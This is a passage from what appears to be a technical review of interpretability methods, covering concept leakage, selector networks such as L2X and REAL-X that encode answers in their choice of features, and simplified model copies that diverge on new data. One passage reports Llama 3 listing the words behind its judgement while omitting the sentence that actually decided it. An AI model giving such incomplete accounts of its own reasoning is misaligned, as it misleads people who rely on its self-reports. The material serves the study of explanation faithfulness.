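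Rounding every score to yes or no removes the leak in the bird example. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back to about 50 percent on tasks where the concepts were irrelevant. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture much of the data. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models also do not round their scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports strong leakage in a related design, the label-free concept bottleneck model, whose final layer picks up class information from continuous scores.

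*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as occurring when a concept's score has more mutual information with the correct answer than the concept's true value does. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The paper treats residual terms like the one used by Yuksekgonul and colleagues as a direct route for leakage. A low leakage score doesn't establish that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

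*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* found that on CIFAR-100, a classifier using random directions was nearly as accurate as one using the same number of named directions. With enough directions of any kind, a classifier can recover most of the information in the activations.

### The images behind a word

A direction for "dog" represents whatever separated the example images with dogs from those without. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier using two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. For one type of explanation, they fitted a sparse linear model that predicted the classifier's output from the concepts labelled in each image. With ADE20k, the main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, they were "plaything"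 and "road". "Dog" was important for a cornfield only in the Pascal explanation.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the directions that the two collections gave for 32 concepts. The two directions for the same word were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of about 0.08. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because very different directions can identify the same concept. In an experiment from *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, directions with a cosine of 0.02 to the correct ones still identified the concepts 98 percent of the time.

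That paper also provides a more direct test, using artificial images of coloured, textured shapes whose true concepts are known. It compares the usual fitted classifier with one that applies the correct rule for getting from concepts to the 36 classes:

| Source of the concept directions | Concepts right | Classes right, fitted classifier | Classes right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
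| Very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The fitted classifier learns to compensate for wrong concepts, so its accuracy stays near 100 percent even when the correct rule does little better than guessing. Random mistakes in the labels do much less harm than consistent ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water. The paper proposes checking how well concepts transfer by training a small classifier to tell the concept images from the task images, which requires no concept labels for the task. The more easily this classifier told them apart, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9.

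Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a further doubt about such explanations, because the concepts can be harder to learn than the class they explain. "Bathroom" scored 43 out of 100 for how well a model can learn to recognise it, while the five concepts used to explain it, including "toilet" and "shower", scored between 10 and 40. A network that recognises bathrooms better than toilets probably does not recognise bathrooms by first finding the toilet. However, the scene classifier and the concept detectors learned from different images, which may account for part of the gap.

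### How many concepts people will use

The bird classifier of Yuksekgonul and colleagues uses 112 concepts, and other methods use more than a thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested shorter lists with 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. The interface then added up the weights of the marked concepts for each of four possible classes. Another group saw ten example images per class instead of a concept list.

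| Explanation | Concepts present that people marked | Model's class identified | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often the class with the highest total matched the model's class. The researchers chose photographs for which the correct concepts always gave the model's class, so every error in that column came from people misjudging the concepts. The explanations were barely more useful than example images, which took less time.

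The researchers recommend at most 32 concepts, mainly because of what people said they preferred. Eighty-two percent chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. People missed more concepts with 16 than with 8, so the number they can use reliably may be well below 32.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used only six concepts. Like the post-hoc design, their models had a fixed network, a support vector machine for each concept and a linear classifier, but they recorded each concept only as detected or not detected. Across two studies, 705 people judged whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

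| Help from the model | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts along with the label made no significant difference overall. It did help them avoid repeating the model's mistakes on emails, where accuracy rose from 55 to 68 percent. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Those who changed concepts in the sparrow study reached 86 percent accuracy, significantly more than people who saw only the label, but they may also have been more motivated. In the email study, where the concepts were more subjective, changing them did not improve accuracy.

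### Concepts without a word

All these problems can arise even when the network uses concepts that people have words for. Qi and colleagues kept human vocabulary out of XNN because a network might also use concepts that people have no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point to evidence from chess. Researchers extracted concepts that were new to human players from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. A list of existing chess terms could not have named these concepts, but people could still learn them.

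Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for such concepts. They argue that a longer description in existing words would be too cumbersome to use and combine with other ideas. They also argue that a familiar word can mislead, because a network's version of "sentiment" probably differs from ours in ways the shared name hides.

The vocabulary can also lack ordinary concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a unit that seemed to respond to shops. The labelled images had no "shop" category, so the method chose related labels such as "trader name". Adding the missing word fixed this, but a person first had to look at the images and notice what was missing. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the network's activations instead of starting from a fixed list. It then has a language model that can read images describe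 the concepts, and selects some of them for the bottleneck. This order is closer to XNN's, with a model in place of the human annotators.

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) try to detect when a vocabulary is incomplete by looking for contradictions between the concepts it contains. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Going underground brings this person closer to both poles, which they can't explain without the concept of depth.

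To measure such contradictions, the researchers compare the directions *q*₁ and *q*₂ of two named concepts with an unnamed direction *d* from a sparse autoencoder. The similarity of two directions *u* and *v* is

S(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀF*v* / √(*u*ᵀF*u* × *v*ᵀF*v*),

where the matrix F gives more weight to directions that change a classifier's decision in uncertain cases. The three directions are frustrated if S(*q*₁, *q*₂) has the opposite sign to S(*q*₁, *d*) × S(*q*₂, *d*). For example, "positive sentiment" and "negative sentiment" might have a similarity of −0.5, while "strength of feeling" has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with them. The product is 0.42, which is positive, so the triplet is frustrated. The frustration of a pair of named concepts is the largest such product, ignoring its sign, over all the unnamed directions that conflict with them.

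In 600 simulated datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when the missing concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them or was unrelated. They also predicted the known concepts less accurately. An unrestricted network did about equally well whether the missing concept conflicted with the known ones or reinforced them, so the conflict did not make the task itself harder.

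The researchers then tested the measure on sarcasm in news headlines, with strength of feeling as the missing concept, and on telling gulls from terns, with a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tests, frustration fell when they added the third concept to the model. The evidence is weak, because the p-value was 0.0488 each time and came from ten rounds of cross-validation that shared most of their training data. The measure also cannot be applied to a linear classifier like the original networks' last layers, because F would then contain only one direction, every similarity would be 1 or −1, and no triplet could be frustrated. The researchers already had a name and labels for each concept they left out, so the tests don't show whether the measure can help people find a concept that nobody has named.

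## Selector networks that pick out parts of the input

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) builds explanations from parts of the input, such as the words of a film review, because people can already read them. Features computed inside a network need names before people can use them. The method, L2X, trains two networks. The selector takes the whole review as input and picks ten words, and the predictor is trained to reproduce the decision network's output from those words alone. The ten words are the bottleneck. The explanation is sparse in the sense that few parts of any one input reach the predictor, though the selected words can be quite different for another review.

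L2X is also fast, because a trained selector explains each input in a single pass. Two common explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, run the decision network thousands of times per input.

### From mutual information to a loss

Let *S* be the set of *k* words that the selector picks from a review, *x*_S the words themselves, and *Y* an answer drawn from the decision network's probabilities. L2X looks for the selector that maximises the mutual information between *x*_S and *Y*, which is

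average of log P(*Y* | *x*_S) − average of log P(*Y*).

The second average is the same for every selector, so only the first matters. P(*Y* | *x*_S) is the probability that an ideal observer who sees only the selected words would give to the network's answer.

Computing this probability exactly would mean averaging the network's output over all possible reviews with those ten words in those places. L2X instead uses the predictor's estimate, Q(*Y* | *x*_S). The average of log Q cannot exceed the average of log P, so it is a lower bound that training can raise. Suppose the network calls 80 percent of the reviews with certain words positive. A predictor that gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. One that gives 0.6 scores −0.59, and one that gives 0.95 scores −0.64, so a bad estimate makes the words look less informative than they are.

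Chen and colleagues pad or cut each review to 400 words, so there are about 26 billion billion ways to choose ten of them. A single predictor handles every possible selection by taking the whole review as input, with zeros in place of the unselected words.

A further difficulty is that a word is either in or out. A small change in the selector's scores usually leaves the selection as it was, so training gets no hint about which way to adjust them. During training, L2X therefore gives each word a weight between 0 and 1. It adds random noise to the words' scores, divides the results by a "temperature" of 0.1 and applies the softmax. If three words have noisy scores of 2.0, 1.7 and 0.5, their weights are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00, which is almost a choice of one word. (With a temperature of 1 they would be 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11.) L2X repeats the draw *k* times with fresh noise and keeps each word's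 largest weight, *V*. Both networks then train together to maximise

average of Σ P(*y* | *x*) × log Q(*y* | *V* × *x*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*, and P(*y* | *x*) is the decision network's output for the full review. After training, the selector drops the noise and picks the *k* words with the highest scores.

### Ten words from a film review

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative, each with about 90 percent accuracy, and on one that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights. The reviews averaged 231 words.

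| Decision network | Selected parts | Decision unchanged | People agree with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word by word | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, sentence by sentence | 1 sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |
| Threes and eights | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | – |

For the third column, the researchers set everything but the selected parts of the input to zero and checked whether the decision network still made the same decision. For the last column, crowdworkers judged 500 reviews from the selected words or sentence alone. People who read the full reviews agreed with the word-based network 83.3 percent of the time, about as often as those who saw only the ten selected words. The 1.1-point difference amounts to five or six reviews and could easily be chance. The crowdworkers judged some selections neutral, and the paper does not make clear whether these counted as errors.

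Chen and colleagues conclude that the words can help people understand the model's behaviour, but their result supports only the narrower claim that the words point to the same verdict as the network's. A selector could predict the verdict from the full review and then pick words that match it, such as "boring" for a negative one. People would then agree with the network just as often, even if the network had based its decision on something else.

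### When the choice of pixel gives away the answer

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a worse failure, in which the selected parts need not be evidence for anything. For example, a dataset might contain handwritten zeros and ones whose corner pixels are always black, with the value 0. The selector hides a pixel by setting it to −1, a value no real pixel has.

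| Digit | Pixel the selector shows | Top-left value the predictor receives | Bottom-right value the predictor receives | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Top left | 0 | −1 | Zero |
| One | Bottom right | −1 | 0 | One |

The predictor is always right, although both corners look the same in every image, because the selector classifies the image itself and passes on the result through its choice of corner. Nobody designed this code, but training the two networks together rewards any arrangement that conveys the answer to the predictor. Jethani and colleagues say that such a selection "encodes" the prediction.

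The code works because P(*Y* | *x*_S) is ambiguous. If the ideal observer knows only that the top-left pixel is black, zero and one are equally likely. If the observer also knows that the selector chose to show this pixel, the digit must be a zero. A reader assumes the first meaning, but joint training optimises the second. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the information-theoretic reading of L2X requires, among other conditions, that the predictor's output equal the true probability of the answer given the selected features.

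Jethani and colleagues prove that, under joint training with a penalty on the number of features selected, the best solution selects at most one feature if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes. It may select none, because an empty selection can also serve as a signal. In their experiment on the ten handwritten digits, L2X identified the digit from a single pixel out of 784 with 96.0 percent accuracy, compared with 97.8 percent for a network given the whole image.

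Codes can also arise in text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review from which a jointly trained selector picked only a full stop. They chose this example for effect, but they also tested how such codes begin. A predictor trained on an arbitrary tenth of each review's text reached about 95 percent accuracy on its training reviews, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58 percent on the same fragments. The higher accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so much of it probably came from memorisation. In joint training, however, the selector would be rewarded for supplying whatever accidental pattern the predictor had learned. The same risk exists wherever an encoder and a decoder learn together, as in some explanation networks for language models, and a close match can mislead in other ways too.

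### Features that disappear from the explanation

Joint training can also lead the selector to omit a feature that matters in every case. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can show only the relevant image and leave troponin out of the explanation, because the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives.

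Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove in *Hide&Seek* that this can happen with any "switch feature", one that affects the answer only through the range it falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of hot drinks below 20 degrees and of iced drinks above. The selector can hide the temperature on warm days and show it on cold ones, so that a missing temperature means "warm". The predictions stay the same, but the explanation has one fewer feature on warm days. If each selected feature adds λ to the loss and half the days are warm, the misleading explanation has an average loss λ/2 lower than the correct one.

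In their simulations, the switch feature was equally likely to fall in either of two ranges, so this trick would hide it half the time. INVASE, a jointly trained method that can select a different number of features for each input, found it in about 51 percent of cases, and L2X found it in about 58 percent.

### A predictor trained on random subsets

REAL-X, the remedy of Jethani and colleagues, trains the predictor without using the selector's choices. In every training example, each feature is independently kept or hidden with equal probability, and the predictor learns to give the answer from the visible features. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, with a penalty of λ for each one.

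In the corner example, the predictor now receives the top-left pixel equally often with zeros and with ones, so it never learns to link the selector's choice of corner to a digit. Given only that pixel, its best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each digit, which scores log 0.5 = −0.69. Suppose a pixel in the centre is white in 90 percent of the ones and 10 percent of the zeros. Showing this pixel every time scores 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1 = −0.33, so the selector does better by showing real evidence than by encoding the digit in its choice of corner.

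EVAL-X uses the same idea to test selectors. It trains a separate evaluator on random subsets of the input and measures how well this evaluator predicts the answer from the parts that any selector has chosen. The two common checks were unsuitable because the original decision network was not trained on mostly blank inputs, and a new network trained on the selections would learn how the selector encodes the answer in its choice of parts.

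Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which optimises its selector in the same way as REAL-X but trains it jointly with the predictor. The table shows results for the handwritten digits and for three simulated tasks with a switch feature:

| Method | Digits: accuracy with own predictor | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | Simulated: switch feature selected | Simulated: selections that were irrelevant |
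|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24–62% | 19–22% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 38–47% | 1–3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 25–35% | 1–2% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 3–11% |

L2X looks best on the digits when evaluated with its own predictor, but with EVAL-X it does about as well as always answering "one", the most common digit in the test set. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most informative because it comes closest to isolating the effect of joint training.

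EVAL-X has two weaknesses as an evaluator here. REAL-X trains its selector against a predictor of the same design, so the selector has already been optimised for a similar score. EVAL-X is also trained on very few short explanations. When each of 784 pixels is visible with probability one half, a training image has about 392 visible pixels and practically never fewer than 300, so the score for a single pixel is an extrapolation. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X gave similar results to networks trained separately on each subset, but nobody could run that check for every subset of 784 pixels.

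The simulated tasks do not have these problems, because the researchers knew which features mattered. As a further check, two radiologists looked at what each method had selected from 50 chest X-rays and ranked the selections by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. On a collection of X-rays in which about half the patients had the condition, the jointly trained methods had classified at least 73 percent correctly with their own predictors, but only 52 to 54 percent under EVAL-X.

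In these experiments the predictors learned the correct labels and not a decision network's outputs, but jointly trained networks could encode either.

### What the remedy costs

REAL-X selects more irrelevant features than BASE-X, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to its predictor having to handle random selections. On the simulated tasks, REAL-X's accuracy with its own predictor was also up to one percentage point lower than BASE-X's. Ellinson and colleagues attribute the predictor's difficulty to the number of possible subsets, which doubles with each added feature. A jointly trained predictor only has to predict well from the subsets its selector uses.

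Later tests by Ellinson and colleagues confirmed both the benefit and the drawback. REAL-X again found the switch feature every time. The researchers also made up answers for real credit-card records, whose features are strongly correlated, and scored each method on how well its selections matched the features that determined the answers. REAL-X did worse than INVASE on five of the six tasks, including all three without a switch feature. Training and explaining 10,000 examples took REAL-X 76 seconds on the simulated data, compared with 3 seconds for L2X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

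Ellinson and colleagues propose Hide&Seek, which keeps joint training but replaces each hidden feature with a value drawn at random from the data, so a hidden temperature looks like any other temperature. In the corner example, a hidden corner would be black like a visible one, so the predictor could not tell which corner the selector had chosen. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds and typically found the switch feature every time. When the features were strongly correlated, it still found the switch feature more than 99 percent of the time.

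They argue that leakage would be impossible if the method hid features completely and drew each replacement to fit the visible ones, because the predictor's input would then have the same distribution as the original data. This does not hold if the selection depends on the values it hides. Suppose a selector shows a coin when it lands heads and replaces it with a fresh toss when it lands tails. The predictor will receive heads three quarters of the time, and whenever it receives tails, the original coin must have been tails. The experiments support Hide&Seek better than this argument does.

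Liu and colleagues also keep joint training, but add a third network that attacks the predictor. The attacker picks parts of a review that make the predictor give the wrong answer, and the predictor learns to treat those parts as uninformative. After this training, the attacker succeeded about half the time, down from a much higher rate. In all nine comparisons with the standard method on beer reviews, the selections overlapped more with passages people had marked as relevant. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. This suggests that the selections are more sensible, but each result came from a single training run, and the study did not include REAL-X.

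### Real evidence, chosen to fit

A selector trained with REAL-X still reads the whole input before it chooses. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this as a flaw in the whole approach. The selector may first predict an answer, then pick text it has learned will lead the predictor to the same answer. Random subsets stop it from conveying the answer through a meaningless corner pixel, but not through a word that suggests the answer.

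Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily such selections pass EVAL-X. They took a film-review classifier with 92.5 percent accuracy and, for each review, picked the words most typical of the predicted label, using no other information about how the classifier worked. Under EVAL-X, ten such words gave 83.7 percent accuracy and a hundred gave 92.4 percent. The high scores are reasonable because the words are real evidence about the review, but they reveal nothing about what the classifier relied on.

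Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea of encoding into a definition. A selection encodes if

P(*y* | *x*_S, and the selector chose *S*) ≠ P(*y* | *x*_S)

for some selections that actually occur. For the top-left corner, the probability of "zero" is 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. The definition also covers a selector that reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great" and shows only "terrible". The word suggests the right verdict, but it describes the day.

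Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. However, a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable, and the highest-scoring selection within the limit may then encode. They demonstrate this with images that combine a colour with two photographs of cats or dogs. The colour determines whether the upper or the lower photograph supplies the label, and the selector can show only one part of the image.

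If the two colours are equally common, and so are cats and dogs, an observer who sees only a dog in the lower photograph should give "dog" a probability of 0.75, because the upper photograph may be the one that determines the label. Showing the lower photograph every time scores 0.75 × log 0.75 + 0.25 × log 0.25 = −0.56. A selector that uses the colour to choose the right photograph, but doesn't show the colour, scores log 0.75 = −0.29, because it always shows the correct animal. In the experiment the scores were −0.61 and −0.41, so EVAL-X gave a higher score to the selection that concealed the colour. REAL-X learned this selection for the whole dataset. On simulated data, where it could choose only one feature, it did the equivalent on at least 80 percent of inputs.

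This is consistent with the other results, in which REAL-X always found the switch feature, because there it could select as many features as it needed. The remedy prevents arbitrary codes, but it protects against hidden switches only if the explanation can include every feature that matters. Short explanations, which the method is meant to produce, are therefore the most likely to encode.

STRIPE-X, the test that Puli and colleagues propose instead, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is 20 times the mutual information between the answer and whether the selector made this choice, given the selected values. With the penalty, the score for the selection that concealed the colour fell to −0.87, below the −0.61 for always showing the lower photograph. Estimating the penalty requires further networks, and the factor of 20 also magnifies their errors.

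The researchers also used STRIPE-X on selections by Llama 3, a 2024 language model. Llama 3 had to judge short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. It also had to list all the words it had based its judgement on. In more than 70 percent of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

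## Simplified copies that agree in testing and differ elsewhere

XNN reproduced the bird classifier's logits closely, but a close match does not show that an explanation captures how a network decides. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should not rely on simplified copies when the stakes are high.

### Why a simple copy must be wrong somewhere

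Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. People could use a perfect copy in place of the original, but any other copy is wrong about some inputs. If a copy agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, someone who doesn't know which inputs it gets wrong cannot trust it or the original. Rudin concludes that people should use models that are interpretable from the start for decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

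This conclusion holds only if interpretable models are accurate enough. Rudin says they usually are when the data consist of meaningful features such as age. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data. COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. For photographs, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy.

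The argument that a perfect copy would replace the original applies only to copies that take the same inputs. XNN takes VGG19's activations as its input, so it could not replace VGG19 even if it matched every logit, but only because it leaves most of VGG19's computation unexplained. The point about the unreliable tenth is also weaker than it looks, since anyone who runs both networks can check whether they agree on a given input.

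Rudin's more serious objection is that two models can produce the same output for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has worked with, so a copy that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Anyone who treated the copy as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

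### Can an incomplete explanation still be useful?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientific models have never had to be strictly true. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the forces between molecules but is still useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on those explanations. They cite one experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. They acknowledge that in other studies explanations made people's decisions worse.

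These results show that an approximate explanation can help with the kinds of cases people saw in the experiments. Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know it fails at high pressure. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise argues that an explanation's value depends on knowing where and how it departs from the model. Users of an explanation network rarely know this.

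*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also points out that interpretable models are themselves simplifications of the world. But even when an interpretable model is wrong about the world, the reasons it gives are the ones behind its decision, whereas an inaccurate copy gives the wrong reasons for another model's decision.

Qi and colleagues also hoped XNN might reveal patterns that doctors have no word for. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model cannot establish how the world works. Such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs independent evidence.

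A more practical reply to Rudin is to use the copy to make the decisions. In the naming study, replacing the original logit with XNN's estimate hardly affected accuracy. The weighted sum of x-features would then describe the last step exactly, as with the refitted layer of Wong and colleagues, and disagreement with the original logit would no longer matter. People would still need to know what the x-features are.

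### Two features that always occur together

In this invented example, the decision network's goldfinch logit depends only on gold on the wing. The test photographs show adult goldfinches, which have gold on the wing and a red forehead, and sparrows, which have neither.

| Photograph | Gold on the wing | Red forehead | Decision network's logit | Copy using gold | Copy using red | Copy using both |
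|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult goldfinch (test) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Sparrow (test) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Young goldfinch (new) | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Redpoll (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

All three copies match the decision network perfectly on the test photographs, as would any copy whose two weights add up to 8. Testing on a million more adult goldfinches and sparrows would not separate them, because the copies differ only on birds with one feature and not the other. Which copy training produces therefore depends on something else, such as a penalty on the weights. A penalty on squared weights is 64 for either copy with one feature and 32 for the copy with both, so it would favour a copy that is half wrong.

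Training data can also fail to determine which rule a decision network learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, while every invalid string failed both tests, so a network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting.

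All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of strings. The researchers then tried strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Some networks accepted nearly all of these strings and others rejected most of them. A small group judged them by the first bracket alone, a rule that would have failed on half of the familiar invalid strings. A copy that matched one of these networks on familiar strings would have matched the others about as well, so its score could not show which rule the network would follow on new kinds of strings.

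### Simplifying a transformer

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified copies of a network stay faithful on new kinds of data. They simplified the attention step in transformers. At each position in a text, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with similar lists, called keys, for the positions so far. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from the key's position.

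The researchers simplified the queries and keys in two ways, using 1,000 training texts. One method kept only the few directions that captured most of their variation. The other grouped them into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. A third simplification, which needed no data, kept the queries and keys unchanged but made the attention head take information only from the best-matching position.

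The main task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The transformers had two layers and 32-dimensional queries and keys, and were trained on 200,000 strings. The researchers simplified the second layer and tested the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions away from their opening brackets.

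A simplified network that kept only four of the original's 32 dimensions made the same predictions as the original almost 100 percent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The simplified queries and keys preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but made the exact depth less clear. The simplified network therefore tended to pick a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar patterns.

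On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original network was right about 75 percent of the time. A version with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Another version, which took information only from the best-matching position, matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on the deeper strings, so it made the original look more capable than it was.

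Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models' predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. One head apparently helped the network copy these words. Simplifying it from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on them to 75 percent for Java and as little as 61 percent for the other languages, counting only characters the original predicted correctly.

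The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, and there was none for more deeply nested Java code. In another task, which turned instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified networks matched the original network as closely on new combinations with the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions. There was a small gap for longer sequences.

These were small networks, and the researchers chose the directions by how much the queries and keys varied. XNN's features have to reproduce the logit, so XNN might preserve a weak but important direction that this method would discard. But XNN is trained to preserve only what matters on the training photographs, so it can still lose a direction that matters only for other kinds. Fitting the copy to new kinds of data might make it agree with the original network on them, as Friedman and colleagues suggest, but researchers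 would have to know in advance which kinds to include.

Eshbaugh trained a network on California housing data from the middle 80 percent of the income range, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs as a simplified copy. The copy's R² with the network fell to 0.289 on the lowest-income tenth of homes but stayed stable on the highest-income tenth. A copy therefore doesn't always get worse on unfamiliar data, and its score on familiar data doesn't predict when it will.

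A copy can even do worse on the input it is meant to explain than on others. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* tested copies fitted to variations of a single input. Measured against a simple reference prediction, they did markedly worse near that input than across all the variations. The paper recommends checking a copy's performance on that input and on any others that matter for the explanation's intended use, as well as its average performance.

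### The explanation network is opaque too

An explanation can also fail on new data even when XNN's outputs still match the original network's. XNN's encoder, which computes the x-features, is too large for anyone to read, so people can judge what an x-feature means only from its heatmaps on photographs they have seen. A name such as "red forehead" may therefore not describe what the feature responds to in a new photograph.

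Suppose the feature labelled "red forehead" responds to anything red near a bird's head. A sparrow next to a red berry gives it a value of 1.5, and its weight of 2 adds 3 to XNN's goldfinch score. The decision network makes the same mistake, so its logit also rises by 3. Because XNN reproduces the change exactly, comparing the two outputs could not reveal that the label misleads readers.

The heatmap might reveal it by highlighting the berry, but heatmaps are not always that specific. Rudin gives an example in which an image classifier's heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog.

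Rudin also warns that adding an explanation means troubleshooting two models instead of one. Wong and colleagues avoid the second network by refitting the last layer, but naming the features is still a problem because they come from layers nobody can read.

### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention test changes something and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In the goldfinch example, researchers could paint over the red forehead in a photograph of an adult, creating a combination of features that was missing from the test data. The decision network's logit would stay at 8, but the logit would drop to 0 in the copy that uses red and to 4 in the copy that uses both.

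Researchers can also intervene inside a network, as Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) do in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their interchange interventions replace some of the network's activations on one input with those from another. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The hypothesis is that it checks the lower and upper bounds separately, then combines the results.

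For example, a $12 item is not between $5 and $10, because it fails the upper check. A $4 item passes the upper check for a range of $2 to $9. If the researchers move the activations for "below the upper bound" from the second question to the first, the model should now answer "yes" to the first. The altered activations are

(I − QᵀQ) × activations for the first question + QᵀQ × activations for the second question,

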